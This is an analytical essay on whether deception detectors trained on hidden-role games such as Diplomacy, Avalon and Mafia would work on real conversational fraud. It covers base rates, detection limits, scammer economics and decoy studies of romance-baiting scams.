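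The researchers therefore compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, who have no special powers to discuss. Five language models judged 480 single statements, half of them by werewolves, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty than villagers did. They also appeared to use more emotional language, but the difference vanished when the researchers removed one Chinese word from their list, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

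Human raters who didn't know the roles found that werewolves defended themselves at greater length than necessary and made more effort to appear trustworthy. These signs are more promising, but nobody checked whether the statements were false. Werewolves may defend themselves at length because other players are accusing them, whether or not what they say is true.

Training can still make a detector much better at a particular game. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Avalon, in which three Good players try to identify two Evil ones. In each round, a leader chooses a team for a quest, and an Evil team member may secretly sabotage the quest. Everyone then discusses the result. The researchers created 250 games, using language models to write nearly all the dialogue. They assigned each speaker one of 37 tactics, such as cherry-picking facts or making a reverse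 accusation. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify the Evil pair from the discussion and the record of quests and votes.

| Detector | Games solved, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, same prompt, untrained | 12 |
| Guessing | about 4 |

These scores are far better than the near-chance results on single Avalon messages in *Looking Into The Past*. The tasks differ, since the detectors here had to identify a pair of players rather than judge a message, but they also had much more evidence. The quest record alone would have been enough to identify the Evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games, so most of the evidence came from the discussion.

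Training helped less in 20 games played by people. The best of the trained versions identified both Evil players in seven games, up from four before training, but the untrained model identified both in eight with a different prompt. Training raised the round-by-round F1 score from 0.43 to 0.58. The human games had an extra player and special roles, which may explain some of the difference. The artificial dialogue was probably also easier, because the researchers had told the models to write some Evil players as clumsy liars who contradicted themselves.

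### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

The drop from artificial to human Avalon happened within a single game. Researchers study larger changes of setting with *cross-corpus testing*, where they train a detector on one collection of texts and test it on another. The detector should still work if it has learned something general about lying, but its accuracy should fall towards guessing if it has learned how people in one setting write.

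*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combined 14 English-language collections of truthful and deceptive texts written by people. They included hotel and book reviews, opinion essays, courtroom testimony, Diplomacy messages and Mafia games from an internet forum. The researchers first tested whether familiar verbal cues pointed the same way in every collection. According to one well-known theory, liars say "I" less often because they want to distance themselves from the lie. In eight of the 14 collections, liars said it more often. Even two collections of Amazon book reviews gave opposite results. No cue was consistent across all the settings, perhaps because people lie for different reasons and with different amounts at stake.

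They then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on all the others. Most detectors did best on the collection they were trained on, and transfer worked better between similar collections. For example, a detector trained on hotel reviews achieved an F1 of 0.76 on a mixed collection of hotel and appliance reviews. Training on the mixed collection and testing on hotel reviews gave 0.66.

Even these better results may have little to do with recognising lies. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, so flagging every review as fake would give an F1 of 0.67, slightly more than the detector achieved. The 0.76 is harder to judge, because the paper is inconsistent about whether 30% or 70% of the mixed collection was deceptive. If it was 70%, flagging everything would have given 0.82.

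The detectors trained on Mafia and Diplomacy had an F1 of 0. Their accuracy figures, 77% and 95%, match the shares of truthful texts in the two collections, so they had apparently learned to label every text truthful. Velutharambath and Klinger blame the small share of lies in Diplomacy and the length of the Mafia texts, each of which contained everything a player wrote in a game and was several times longer than RoBERTa can process at once. Because these detectors hadn't learned any signs of lying, their failure doesn't show that signs of lying in games are useless elsewhere.

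Newer systems that use video and sound as well as words transfer somewhat better. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a detector trained on two collections of recordings and tested on a third. Its accuracy averaged 60.1% across the three possible combinations, compared with 51.9% without the components the researchers added. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a model learned to recognise six ways of handling information in conversation, then judged 121 truthful and deceptive courtroom videos without having trained on any courtroom examples. The extra training raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 62.0%, or 11 more videos judged correctly. Courtroom testimony is real and the stakes are high, so this is some evidence that signs of deception can carry over. But a detector that is wrong about 38% of the time would be little use to a bank or a messaging service.

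### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Many datasets in this research label a whole text as either true or deceptive, but liars often change only part of a true story, which psychologists call embedding a lie. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to describe a real event in their lives and to write a version with false details that would benefit them. The participants then marked what they had made up.

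One participant described a minor car accident and then exaggerated it for a larger payout. In both versions, an elderly driver ignored a stop sign and hit a car carrying the participant's mother and dog. The false version said that the driver was approaching at speed and that the mother badly hurt her leg while protecting the dog. Almost everything else was true. On average, the false parts made up about a third of the words in a deceptive account, and participants based 36% of these lies on their own past experiences.

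The best detector, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on these accounts, classified 64% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The accounts it got right contained slightly more invented material than those it got wrong. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a detector from earlier research that had been 79% accurate on opinions, memories and stated plans. On the new accounts its accuracy fell to 56%, and it identified only 35% of the deceptive ones.

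Unfamiliar material explains little of that drop. The earlier detector was a version of FLAN-T5, another language model, and Loconte and Kleinberg trained a model of the same type and size on the new accounts. It reached only 60%, so training on the right material recovered about four of the 23 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to how similar the deceptive accounts were to the true ones, although the amount of training data also differed. More examples from the same setting might help a detector handle unfamiliar vocabulary, but they can't help when the text contains no evidence of the lie, as in the accident report, where nothing shows whether the mother hurt her leg.

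### From games to real fraud

No one appears to have published results in 2025 or 2026 from training a detector on games and testing it on real fraud. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention scams and phishing among the reasons for studying deception, but chose Diplomacy because detection is easier to evaluate there. Saad and colleagues say they haven't tested their detector outside Avalon, and that existing tests of deception in areas such as healthcare would need a new format because the data have no hidden roles. Ibraheem and colleagues warn that their results apply only to Mafia and call for tests on other kinds of deception before anyone uses such detectors in the real world.

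The missing experiment would test a detector trained on games, without further training, on real scam conversations mixed with honest ones between strangers. The honest conversations are needed because a detector that flags everyone would otherwise appear to work very well. Transfer from one type of scam to another is a separate question, since the training and test data would both come from fraud.

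Until someone runs that experiment, hidden-role games are most useful for comparing detectors under the same conditions, for instance to test whether reading the whole conversation works better than reading one player's messages. They are much less informative about how a detector would perform on fraud, partly because everyone in the game knows that someone is lying. Honest players accuse each other and defend themselves, which honest strangers on a dating app seldom do, so a detector trained on the games learns to distinguish liars from innocent people who are under suspicion.

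Knowing that there is a liar also doesn't make people good at finding one. In *RogueAI* (2026), people questioned AI agents in invented scenarios, including an email breach and a theft of bank credentials, and tried to pick out the deceptive one. They succeeded in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with 50% for guessing, and asking more questions didn't clearly help.

The stakes are also low. The human study paid players $2.50 whether they won or lost, so neither a mafioso who was caught nor a bystander who trusted the wrong person lost money. Language models have nothing to lose. People with more at stake may lie more carefully, or become nervous and lie worse, and these games can't show which.

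Finally, hidden-role games are short. The 28 human games that Kao and colleagues reused lasted about three game days on average, which allowed less than eight minutes of open discussion. That gives a mafioso time to deflect an accusation but not to befriend anyone. In the Jason conversation, by contrast, the push to install a trading app came only on day 12.

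## What a game fixes and a scam leaves open

The rules of a game settle who is taking part, what they can do, what counts as winning and when play stops, but nothing settles these things for two strangers on a dating app. Game detectors benefit greatly from such rules. CTRL-D could put a value on Austria's offer to Italy because the board showed where every army stood, and researchers could score its answers because the players had labelled their own lies.

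### Six differences

| | Diplomacy | Conversational scam |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Orders to listed units on a fixed map | Any request, including new ones |
| Payoffs | Supply centres, with 18 of 34 needed to win | Money for the scammer; money, company or hope for the victim |
| Identity | Seven countries, each with one player | A persona the scammer can invent and discard |
| Ground truth | Written orders and players' own labels | Victims' reports, often late or missing |
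| Awareness | Everyone expects lies | Often only the scammer knows |
| Length | Turns, with orders to check after each | Minutes to months, with no regular check |

A Diplomacy player has an enormous number of possible orders, but software can generate them all from the map and the rules. Nobody can list everything a scammer might ask for. But the scammer's payoff is easier to guess than a Diplomacy player's, since it is nearly always money. The victim's payoff is harder to guess, because losing $300 can ruin one person's month and barely affect another's, and a lonely victim may value the daily messages more than any investment return.

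Good Diplomacy players lie sparingly because they keep the same identity all game and the others remember who lied. A scammer whose target becomes suspicious can drop the account and write to someone else under a new name. A Diplomacy player can also ask the five other players what Austria has been telling them, and has good reason to, because everyone expects betrayal. A scam target who believes they have made a friend has no such reason to check with anyone else.

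The lack of reliable labels is probably the most serious problem for anyone building a detector. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that 38% of fraud victims never tell their payment provider or any authority. Suppose researchers label a conversation as a scam only if the victim reported it, and a perfect detector flags 100 scams, 38 of which were never reported. The researchers would count those 38 correct alarms as false and put the detector's precision at 62%.

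Labels also arrive late. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, notes that victims of investment scams usually take longer than other victims to realise what has happened, and that many of the scams it counted in 2025 probably began earlier. A company that trained a detector on last month's chats would therefore label some scams in progress as honest. UK Finance counts a case only if the victim lost money, so its figures leave out every scam that the target saw through.

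At the end of each Diplomacy turn, players can compare what others said with the orders they gave. In a long scam, the victim's first chance to make such a comparison may come when they try to withdraw money.

### What a $300 deposit is worth

CTRL-D's three measures take their names from scams, so it is fair to test them on one. Suppose Nora has been chatting for five weeks with Leo, whom she has never met. Leo says a trading platform has done well for him and suggests a trial deposit of $300, which he says should grow to $330 in a week. If the platform is fake and Leo controls it, the outcomes in dollars are as follows.

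| Nora's move | Leo's move | Nora's gain | Leo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits $300 | Pays back $330 | 30 | −30 |
| Deposits $300 | Keeps the money | −300 | 300 |
| Declines | Either | 0 | 0 |

The bait, what Nora gains if Leo keeps the promise, is $30. The switch, what she loses if he breaks it, is $30 − (−$300) = $330. The edge, what a dishonest Leo gains if she accepts, is $300. These values are simpler to calculate than in Diplomacy, and they look alarming.

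They depend, however, on an assumption about the platform. In Diplomacy, Italy can see that Austria has a unit next to Trieste and so could make the attack. Leo can keep the money only if the platform is fake. If it is a real broker that he happens to like, he can't take her deposit, and his edge is zero. He might write the same messages in both cases.

Nora therefore has to weight the switch by *p*, the probability that the platform is fake. Her expected loss from a betrayal is 330*p*, and her expected gain from depositing, ignoring ordinary investment risk, is:

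30(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 30 − 330*p*

This is positive if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9%. At a *p* of 0.1%, the deposit is worth $29.67 to her, and at 90% it costs her $267. But Nora wanted a detector to tell her whether the platform is fake, and the formulas only turn *p* into a decision; they don't supply *p*.

She could leave *p* out and treat the $330 itself as a warning. The same warning would apply to a real broker recommended by a real friend, or to a loan to her brother, since anyone who hands over money could lose it. A classifier trained on labelled messages, as CTRL-D was, might do better if good labels existed, but the three values alone would not distinguish Leo from an honest friend with the same tip.

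A patient scammer is also harder to detect, because he can profit by returning the $330. Suppose a successful trial gives Leo a 10% chance of persuading Nora to deposit $20,000 next, and cheating her now would end the relationship. Keeping his promise costs $30 and earns an expected $2,000, so he expects to gain $1,970, compared with $300 if he takes the trial deposit. Software that compared Leo's promises with his actions would record a promise kept. UK Finance's data suggest that many scammers are patient in this way. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most of any type, and scammers usually asked for smaller amounts at the start.

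CTRL-D's switch would miss the later theft because it covers only the current turn. Cicero's value function predicts further ahead, but every game it learned from had the same map and the same way of winning. An equivalent for Nora's case would have to predict how much she will be willing to deposit in two months and how losing it would affect her.

For most of the five weeks, bait, switch and edge can't be calculated. When Leo writes "Good morning, did you sleep well?", he proposes no move for Nora and promises none of his own, so the three values are undefined rather than zero. A zero would mean that the message had been valued and found harmless. Messages like this make up nearly all of the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam. Wongkamjan and colleagues had the same problem with the 41 missed lies that had no logical form.

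### The most that text alone can show

If the values are unavailable, a detector has to rely on the words. Its performance then has a mathematical limit, which depends on how much scam conversations differ from honest ones. Better software can approach this limit but not exceed it.

The limit uses the *total variation distance*, which the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event here is any set of conversations that a rule could pick out, such as those that mention bitcoin. If 15% of scams and 5% of honest chats mention bitcoin, the difference for that rule is 0.10. The total variation distance is the largest difference for any rule, however complicated. It is 0 if scams and honest chats have identical distributions and 1 if they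 never overlap.

A detector is also a rule for picking out conversations, and the difference for that rule is its recall minus its false positive rate. It follows that:

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this result, known as Le Cam's lemma, to telling AI-written text from human text, but the lemma holds for any two kinds of text. The paper also shows that a detector always reaches the limit if it flags exactly those conversations that are more probable among scams than among honest chats. Building this detector would require knowing both distributions exactly, so real detectors do worse.

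Suppose the first fifty messages of every chat fall into one of four categories, and the words contain no other useful information. The percentages are invented.

| First fifty messages | Scams | Honest chats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender brings up investing | 15% | 5% | +10 |
| Sender proposes another app | 20% | 15% | +5 |
| Sender proposes meeting in person | 5% | 10% | −5 |
| Small talk only | 60% | 70% | −10 |

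The best rule flags the top two categories. Its recall is 35% and its false positive rate is 20%, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.15. Adding either of the other categories would raise the false positive rate more than the recall. If an operator tolerates a false positive rate of only 10%, recall can't exceed 25%. Chakraborty and colleagues give the upper limit on AUC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.64 here.

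Nobody knows the distance between scams and honest chats in real conversations. Testing any detector on a fair sample of both would give a rough minimum, because the detector's recall minus its false positive rate can't exceed the distance. CTRL-D's results imply a distance of at least about 0.24 between lies and honest messages in Diplomacy, but CTRL-D used the board as well as the words.

A long conversation gives a scammer more time to build trust, but it can also help the detector. Other researchers had used the limit to argue that AI-written text would become impossible to detect as models wrote more like people. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has many samples from the same source, such as all the posts from one Twitter account, and that the distance between human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

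A weak signal becomes more useful over many messages. Suppose 12% of a scammer's messages and 10% of an honest person's contain a mildly suspicious feature, such as a reference to money. For a single message, the distance is only 0.02. Over 300 independent messages, the scammer would average 36 with this feature and the honest person 30. Flagging everyone with 33 or more would catch about 73% of scammers and 31% of honest people, a difference of about 0.42. This is still a poor detector, but it is far better than one that uses a single message.

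The gain depends on the small difference persisting from message to message. Messages in a conversation aren't independent, so one long discussion of house prices could supply all 33 references to money. The scammer also chooses what to write, and if the small talk before the pitch has exactly the same distribution as honest small talk, the distance stays at zero however long it continues. Real scammers probably don't imitate honest small talk perfectly, especially if they reuse the same lines, so length should help somewhat.

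Information from outside the conversation can raise the limit. Suppose the operator of the four-category detector can also see whether anyone has reported the sender's phone number, and that 40% of scammers and 1% of honest people have been reported. Using the reports alone gives a difference of 0.39, more than twice what the words could achieve. If the reports are unrelated to what happens in the chat, adding the words raises the distance only to 0.43.

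Such information is also evidence about *p*, the missing quantity in Nora's calculation. A bank can see that the payee's account is two days old, or that it has received money from other victims, which Leo's messages would never reveal. UK Finance describes mobile networks sending banks signals about scams in progress, and a list of registered investment firms that helps banks and platforms recognise impostors. In 2023, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gave banks behavioural, financial and technical warning signs for romance-baiting scams.

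Scammers can hide some of these signs. According to *Pig Butchering Scams*, a warning from the inspector general of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, scammers tell victims to wire money to shell companies or to send it through legitimate cryptocurrency exchanges. A well-known exchange is a reputable payee with a long history. The suspicious recipient appears only when the victim sends the cryptocurrency on from the exchange, and the victim's bank can't see that transfer.

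### Rare scams and repeated checks

Lies made up 8% of the messages in CTRL-D's main test. The table shows how precision falls as the base rate drops from 8% to three lower values. It assumes a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, run on 100,000 conversations at each rate.

| Share that are scams | Scams caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7,200 | 9,200 | 44% |
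| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% |

The detector is equally good at telling scams from honest chats in every row. But when only one chat in 1,000 is a scam, a person who receives a warning is almost certainly talking to someone honest. The detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its current rate, for half of its alarms to be correct at that base rate.

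Computer-security researchers met this problem when trying to detect network intruders. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of intrusions caught, limits such a system. This limit applies even to very cautious detectors. CTRL-D raised one false alarm in 920 honest messages. If its error rates stayed the same but only one message in 1,000 were a lie, its precision would fall from 95% to about 18%, though this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

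Payment records give a rough idea of realistic base rates. The Central Bank of Ireland found fraud in about one in 10,000 payments in 2025. Open Banking (2026), which monitors British payments made through connected apps, put the figure at one in 4,200 for the first quarter of 2026. Zelle, an American bank-transfer service, says customers report 0.02% of its transactions as fraud or scams. These rates are for payments, not conversations, and they include frauds such as account theft in which the victim spoke to nobody, but miss unreported cases.

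The base rate also depends on which conversations the operator chooses to examine. Most chats on a phone are with family, friends and colleagues. A detector that examined only chats started by unknown senders would have a much higher base rate, though it would miss some scams, such as those from a friend's hijacked account. Outside information can also help separate likely scams from ordinary chats. If one chat in 1,000 is a scam, and reported phone numbers are 40 times as common among scammers as among other senders, a reported number raises the chance of a scam to about 4%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 62%. Together, the two signs might justify blocking a payment, though neither would be enough alone.

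Checking a long chat after every message adds to the false alarms, even at an error rate of only 0.1% per honest message. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one over 300 messages is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of long honest friendships would therefore trigger a warning. If one in 1,000 such chats is a scam and the detector still catches 90% of scams, only about one in 290 people warned would be talking to a scammer.

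Waiting for a second alarm before warning anyone would reduce false warnings. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, only 3.7% of honest 300-message chats would produce two or more alarms. However, warnings would come later and some scams would be missed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a related approach for computer networks, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

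If the errors are correlated, the 26% would be lower, but this remedy would also work less well. Two honest friends who both trade cryptocurrency may set off a detector repeatedly while most people never do, so the friends who caused the first alarm are the most likely to cause the second. Researchers therefore have to measure the false positive rate directly, on whole conversations of realistic length.

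### Scammers choose their targets and change their scripts

CTRL-D looked for lies in messages that Diplomacy players had written years before it existed, so none of the players was trying to evade it. Scammers can notice which approaches stop working. They also choose whom to pursue, which affects what their messages look like.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the scammer as someone with a detection problem of their own. The scammer is looking for people who will eventually pay, and every hour spent on someone who backs out is the cost of a false positive. Let *d* be the share of the population who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who won't. If the scammer pursues a share *t* of the people who would pay and a share *f* of everyone else, the expected profit per person in the population is:

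*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

Pursuing everyone is profitable for a scammer only if *d*, the share of people who would pay, is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain from each person who pays and *C* is the cost of a failed attempt. If 1% of people would pay, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and more so as victims become rarer.

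In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can tell likely victims from others with an AUC of 0.9, and the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of them and 18% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the scammer does best by pursuing 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims by a factor of about 24.

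This may explain why the classic advance-fee email, in which a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune in return for help and, later, fees, is so absurd. On one website that collected such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. Herley argues that an outlandish story puts off people who would see through the scam later, leaving the scammer with the few who might pay. A more plausible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would make less profit.

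The argument is neat, but Herley had no data on which emails made money. The Cognition and Culture blog post *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that beginners may copy an easy, familiar format and mostly fail, while a smaller number of better-written emails bring in the profits. A collection of sent emails can't distinguish between these explanations.

If Herley is right, some scammers benefit from sending emails that sceptical people easily recognise as scams, and a filter should recognise those emails easily too. The friendly opening of a romance-baiting scam, such as a compliment about someone's posts, puts off hardly anyone, so the scammer has to spend time on many people who will never pay. That makes sense only if *G* is very large or *C* is very small. If the gain *G* is $10,000 and the cost *C* is $100 per failed attempt, pursuing everyone is profitable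 if about 1% of people would fall for the scam. If software writes the messages and *C* drops to $1, one person in 10,000 is enough. On Herley's model, cheaper conversation therefore reduces the need for an obvious opening.

The model also supports decoys as a defence. Fake victims who reply but never pay lower the share of profitable targets, and they can hurt the scammer far more than their number suggests. For a scammer with an AUC of 0.9 and a gain of 20 times the cost, Herley calculates that lowering the density of victims from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of people successfully attacked by a factor of 45. The same tenfold drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces that number by a factor of 3,500. These figures assume that the scammer responds by choosing the most profitable strategy, and that decoys look as promising as real victims.

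Scammers can also change what they write after choosing a target. Suppose, in the four-category example, they learn that early talk of investing triggers warnings. They cut it from 15% of chats to 5%, the rate in honest chats, and replace it with small talk. The total variation distance falls from 0.15 to 0.05, so even the best possible detector does much worse, although the software hasn't changed. The only drawback for the scammers is delay, because in some chats the pitch now comes after the fiftieth message.

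British fraud figures are consistent with scammers adapting on a larger scale. UK Finance's count of cases in which scammers impersonated police or bank staff fell by about four-fifths, from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, while investment and romance scams reached their highest recorded levels, at 14,893 and 6,335 cases. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and public education for the fall in impersonation, and says criminals' tactics have evolved. The totals can't show that the same criminals changed methods, since investment and romance scams might have grown anyway. UK Finance also has an interest in drawing attention to scams that begin online, because it represents banks that want technology companies to share the cost of fraud.

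### The request for money

Scams still have some structure. Scammers can chat about anything for weeks, but they make no money until the victim gives them something. At that point there is an amount, a recipient and an action that the victim has to take, much like a proposed move in Diplomacy.

The stages that Sun and colleagues use in PreScam seem to support this argument, but every conversation in that collection is a scam. A simple model given only the number of conversation rounds so far, and none of the words, predicted with an AUC of 0.78 whether the final stage came next. This result concerns when a scam will reach its last stage, and it can't show whether that stage would distinguish scams from honest chats.

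PreScam also can't test whether scams must end in a request, because its format gives every scam an ending. The researchers told a language model to divide each victim's report into an opening, a series of persuasive steps and an outcome. The outcome could be that the victim lost money, that the victim realised it was a scam, or that the scammer disappeared. Most of the conversations had only three to five rounds of persuasion, which makes the end easier to predict from the number of rounds alone.

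The argument still holds when scammers lead the victim to propose investing, because the victim has to send the money even if nobody asks for it. Software reading the chat may then find no request for money, but the bank still has a record of the payment.

A request is stronger evidence of a scam if honest people don't make the same one. Scammers posing as bank staff ask victims to move their savings to a "safe account", a request a real bank has no reason to make. That request alone would be strong evidence. But in a purchase scam, the seller asks to be paid for goods, as an honest seller would. UK Finance counted 175,809 purchase scams in 2025, 71% of all cases in which victims authorised a payment to a fraudster. These sellers may still give themselves away by steering the buyer from a website's secure payment system to a bank transfer.

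Romance scams fall somewhere between these. UK Finance's examples include requests for help with a visa, a health problem or a flight, all of which a real partner might make. A request from someone the victim has never met is more suspicious, but that evidence comes from the history of the relationship.

A warning that comes only with the first request for money can still be useful. UK Finance's figures work out to an average of 1.5 payments per case for purchase scams, 3.8 for investment scams and 9.7 for romance scams. A buyer who has paid for a non-existent phone has usually lost everything the scammer wanted. After the first payment, a romance victim has made, on average, about a tenth of the payments, and the early ones tend to be small. These averages could reflect many victims who paid once and a few who paid dozens of times, but in slow scams there is often money left to save after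 the first transfer.

A request therefore makes the last stage of a scam much more like a game, because there is now a proposal to evaluate. An operator with information about the recipient can estimate the probability that was missing from Nora's calculation. But the request doesn't help detect the scam in the weeks before it, when a warning might have prevented both the victim's attachment and the loss. Some of the clearest requests, such as fees for withdrawing money, also come last, when the scammers already have the victim's deposits.

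## Long scams observed through decoys and insiders

A detector most needs to learn from the friendly early weeks of a long scam, but researchers have very few complete records of them. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no archive of scam transcripts, public or private. Victims can describe what happened only afterwards, and many never come forward. Cryptocurrency tracing shows how much money moved, but not how the scammer persuaded the victim to send it. Scam baiters, hobbyists who string scammers along on camera, have published many conversations, but they favour scams short enough to fit in a video.

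A decoy can record a scam from the first greeting. People who have worked in scam operations can describe what transcripts don't show, such as who was typing and what their instructions were.

### Building a believable victim

Spokoyny and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, built CHATTERBOX, the decoy system behind the Jason conversation. It runs accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky for 37 invented people, who range in age from their thirties to their seventies. The software never writes to anyone first. It likes and reposts popular posts, follows suggested accounts and joins groups so that scammers come across the profiles. It also follows back anyone who follows it, which lets them send private messages.

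A language model writes the replies. Its instructions give each persona a fixed biography, covering family, work, finances and favourite films, and set rules for how the persona behaves. The persona is lonely and trusting, reveals things gradually, makes grammatical mistakes and won't answer trivia questions. Early versions wished people good morning in the evening and ignored gaps of several days, so the researchers stamped every message with the persona's local time and the platform, and told the model to keep ordinary working hours and apologise for long silences. Other software turns incoming photos and voice notes into text. Each persona also has four AI-generated selfies.

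OpenAI's models and Llama 3 were poor at playing victims. They often refused to share even invented personal details, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, which cost about $2 a day.

A human reviewer decides whether to answer each new contact and approves the first ten exchanges. After that, the software may reply by itself, but it stops for review after every ten further messages from the scammer. A reviewer must also approve every selfie and every move to another app. The researchers end any conversation that doesn't clearly look like a scam.

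That last rule protects honest strangers, but it also limits the surviving transcripts to scams that a reviewer could recognise fairly early, so the subtlest openings may be missing. A detector trained on these transcripts would partly learn to reproduce the reviewers' judgement.

### Jason's 28 days

The Jason conversation came from a pilot version of the system.

| Days | Platform | What the stranger did |
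|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Truth Social | Praised Jason's posts, asked about his age, job and routine, sent a selfie, then proposed another app |
| 5–10 | WhatsApp | Sent daily greetings, asked for photos, introduced bitcoin and offered to teach him |
| 10–12 | WhatsApp | Offered advice if Jason described his Coinbase account, sent screenshots, then pushed a trading app |
| 12–28 | WhatsApp | Kept writing, and appealed to Jason's emotions when he didn't install the app |

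Coinbase is a real cryptocurrency exchange, so asking about it would not look suspicious in itself. Jason replied that he had a little over $300 in bitcoin. He also said he was worried that he might not manage the technical steps, and the stranger patiently offered to guide him. Once Jason had confirmed which iPhone he owned, the stranger pushed him to install the app. When he still hadn't installed it, the stranger wrote, "I'm very worried about you."

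Someone reading the whole conversation on day 12 would probably recognise the scam, but Truth Social had only the first five days of it.

### The other conversations

The researchers then ran CHATTERBOX for seven weeks in July and August 2025. Scammers contacted it from 4,725 accounts, and it conversed with 568 of them. The conversations averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46.3 days. These averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, so the typical approach was shorter. The maximum understates how long scams can last, because a seven-week study could not capture a three-month scam in full.

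Scammers asked to change apps in 63.4% of conversations, most often to WhatsApp. About a third of conversations moved there. The paper puts the median request at 11 messages in one passage and 24 in another, both early in the conversation. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp had a median of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with about 20 for those that stayed on the original platform. Moving may encourage scammers to put in more effort, but a conversation also has to last a while before it can move.

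Payment details appeared much later, typically after 70 messages or more. Only 16.9% of conversations contained a web link, payment account or similar detail that investigators could follow up, compared with 36.9% of those that reached WhatsApp. These figures exclude talk of investing that named no account or site. In most conversations, the evidence of a scam was the reviewers' judgement, because the other person never supplied a way to pay.

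The scammers relied mainly on friendliness. A language model that classified their tactics found flattery, shared interests or empathy in 95.7% of conversations, but appeals to authority in only 12.9% and urgency in 6.7%. A detector designed to catch the threats and deadlines of fake bank calls would therefore find few of those cues here. Some scammers raised the subject of fraud themselves. One warned of "many scammers hiding under the guise of cryptocurrencies" and asked whether the persona had met any.

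The scammers also tried to detect fakes. Many asked whether the persona was real, and in 20.1% of conversations they requested a selfie. Others tailored their small talk to the persona, though not always correctly. One sent a baseball fan from Baltimore updates about the Ravens, an American football team.

Decoys meet only the scammers who approach them, in this case people working in English on two social networks. CHATTERBOX can't make voice or video calls, and it never pays, so its transcripts contain none of the later deposits or withdrawal fees. It also steers the conversation, because its model is instructed to insist on WhatsApp, refuse gift cards and get scammers to reveal as many payment methods as possible. The figures on apps and payments therefore partly reflect the decoy's own behaviour.

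### Inside the compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews, held between 2022 and 2025, with 145 people who had taken part in romance-baiting operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, most of them trafficking victims who had worked in compounds under threat of violence. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through aid groups, survivor networks and contacts in the region, and took notes instead of recording the interviews to protect the participants.

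The operations divide their staff by the stages of the scam. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled the extraction of money, management, money laundering and technical work. The researchers reconstructed the division's structure from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but data from one division can't support that claim.

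The junior staff work from playbooks and often paste in ready-made lines. In the first few conversations they must find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether the person is worth more time, which is the selection problem Herley describes. The stranger's early questions to Jason fit this list well.

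Even the stranger's claim to be a beautician matches the interviews. One trafficking survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men wouldn't ask for details and because it suggested the woman had her own money. The decoy transcripts and the interviews are independent evidence, so such matches make both more believable.

Once a target trusts the persona, a junior scammer usually hands the conversation to someone senior. The researchers coded such handovers in 127 of the 145 interviewees' accounts, although their main text attributes the practice to all of them. One worker never learned how the money was taken, because another team took over once the relationship seemed stable. Senior staff then introduce the fake platform and often allow a small withdrawal to convince the target that it works.

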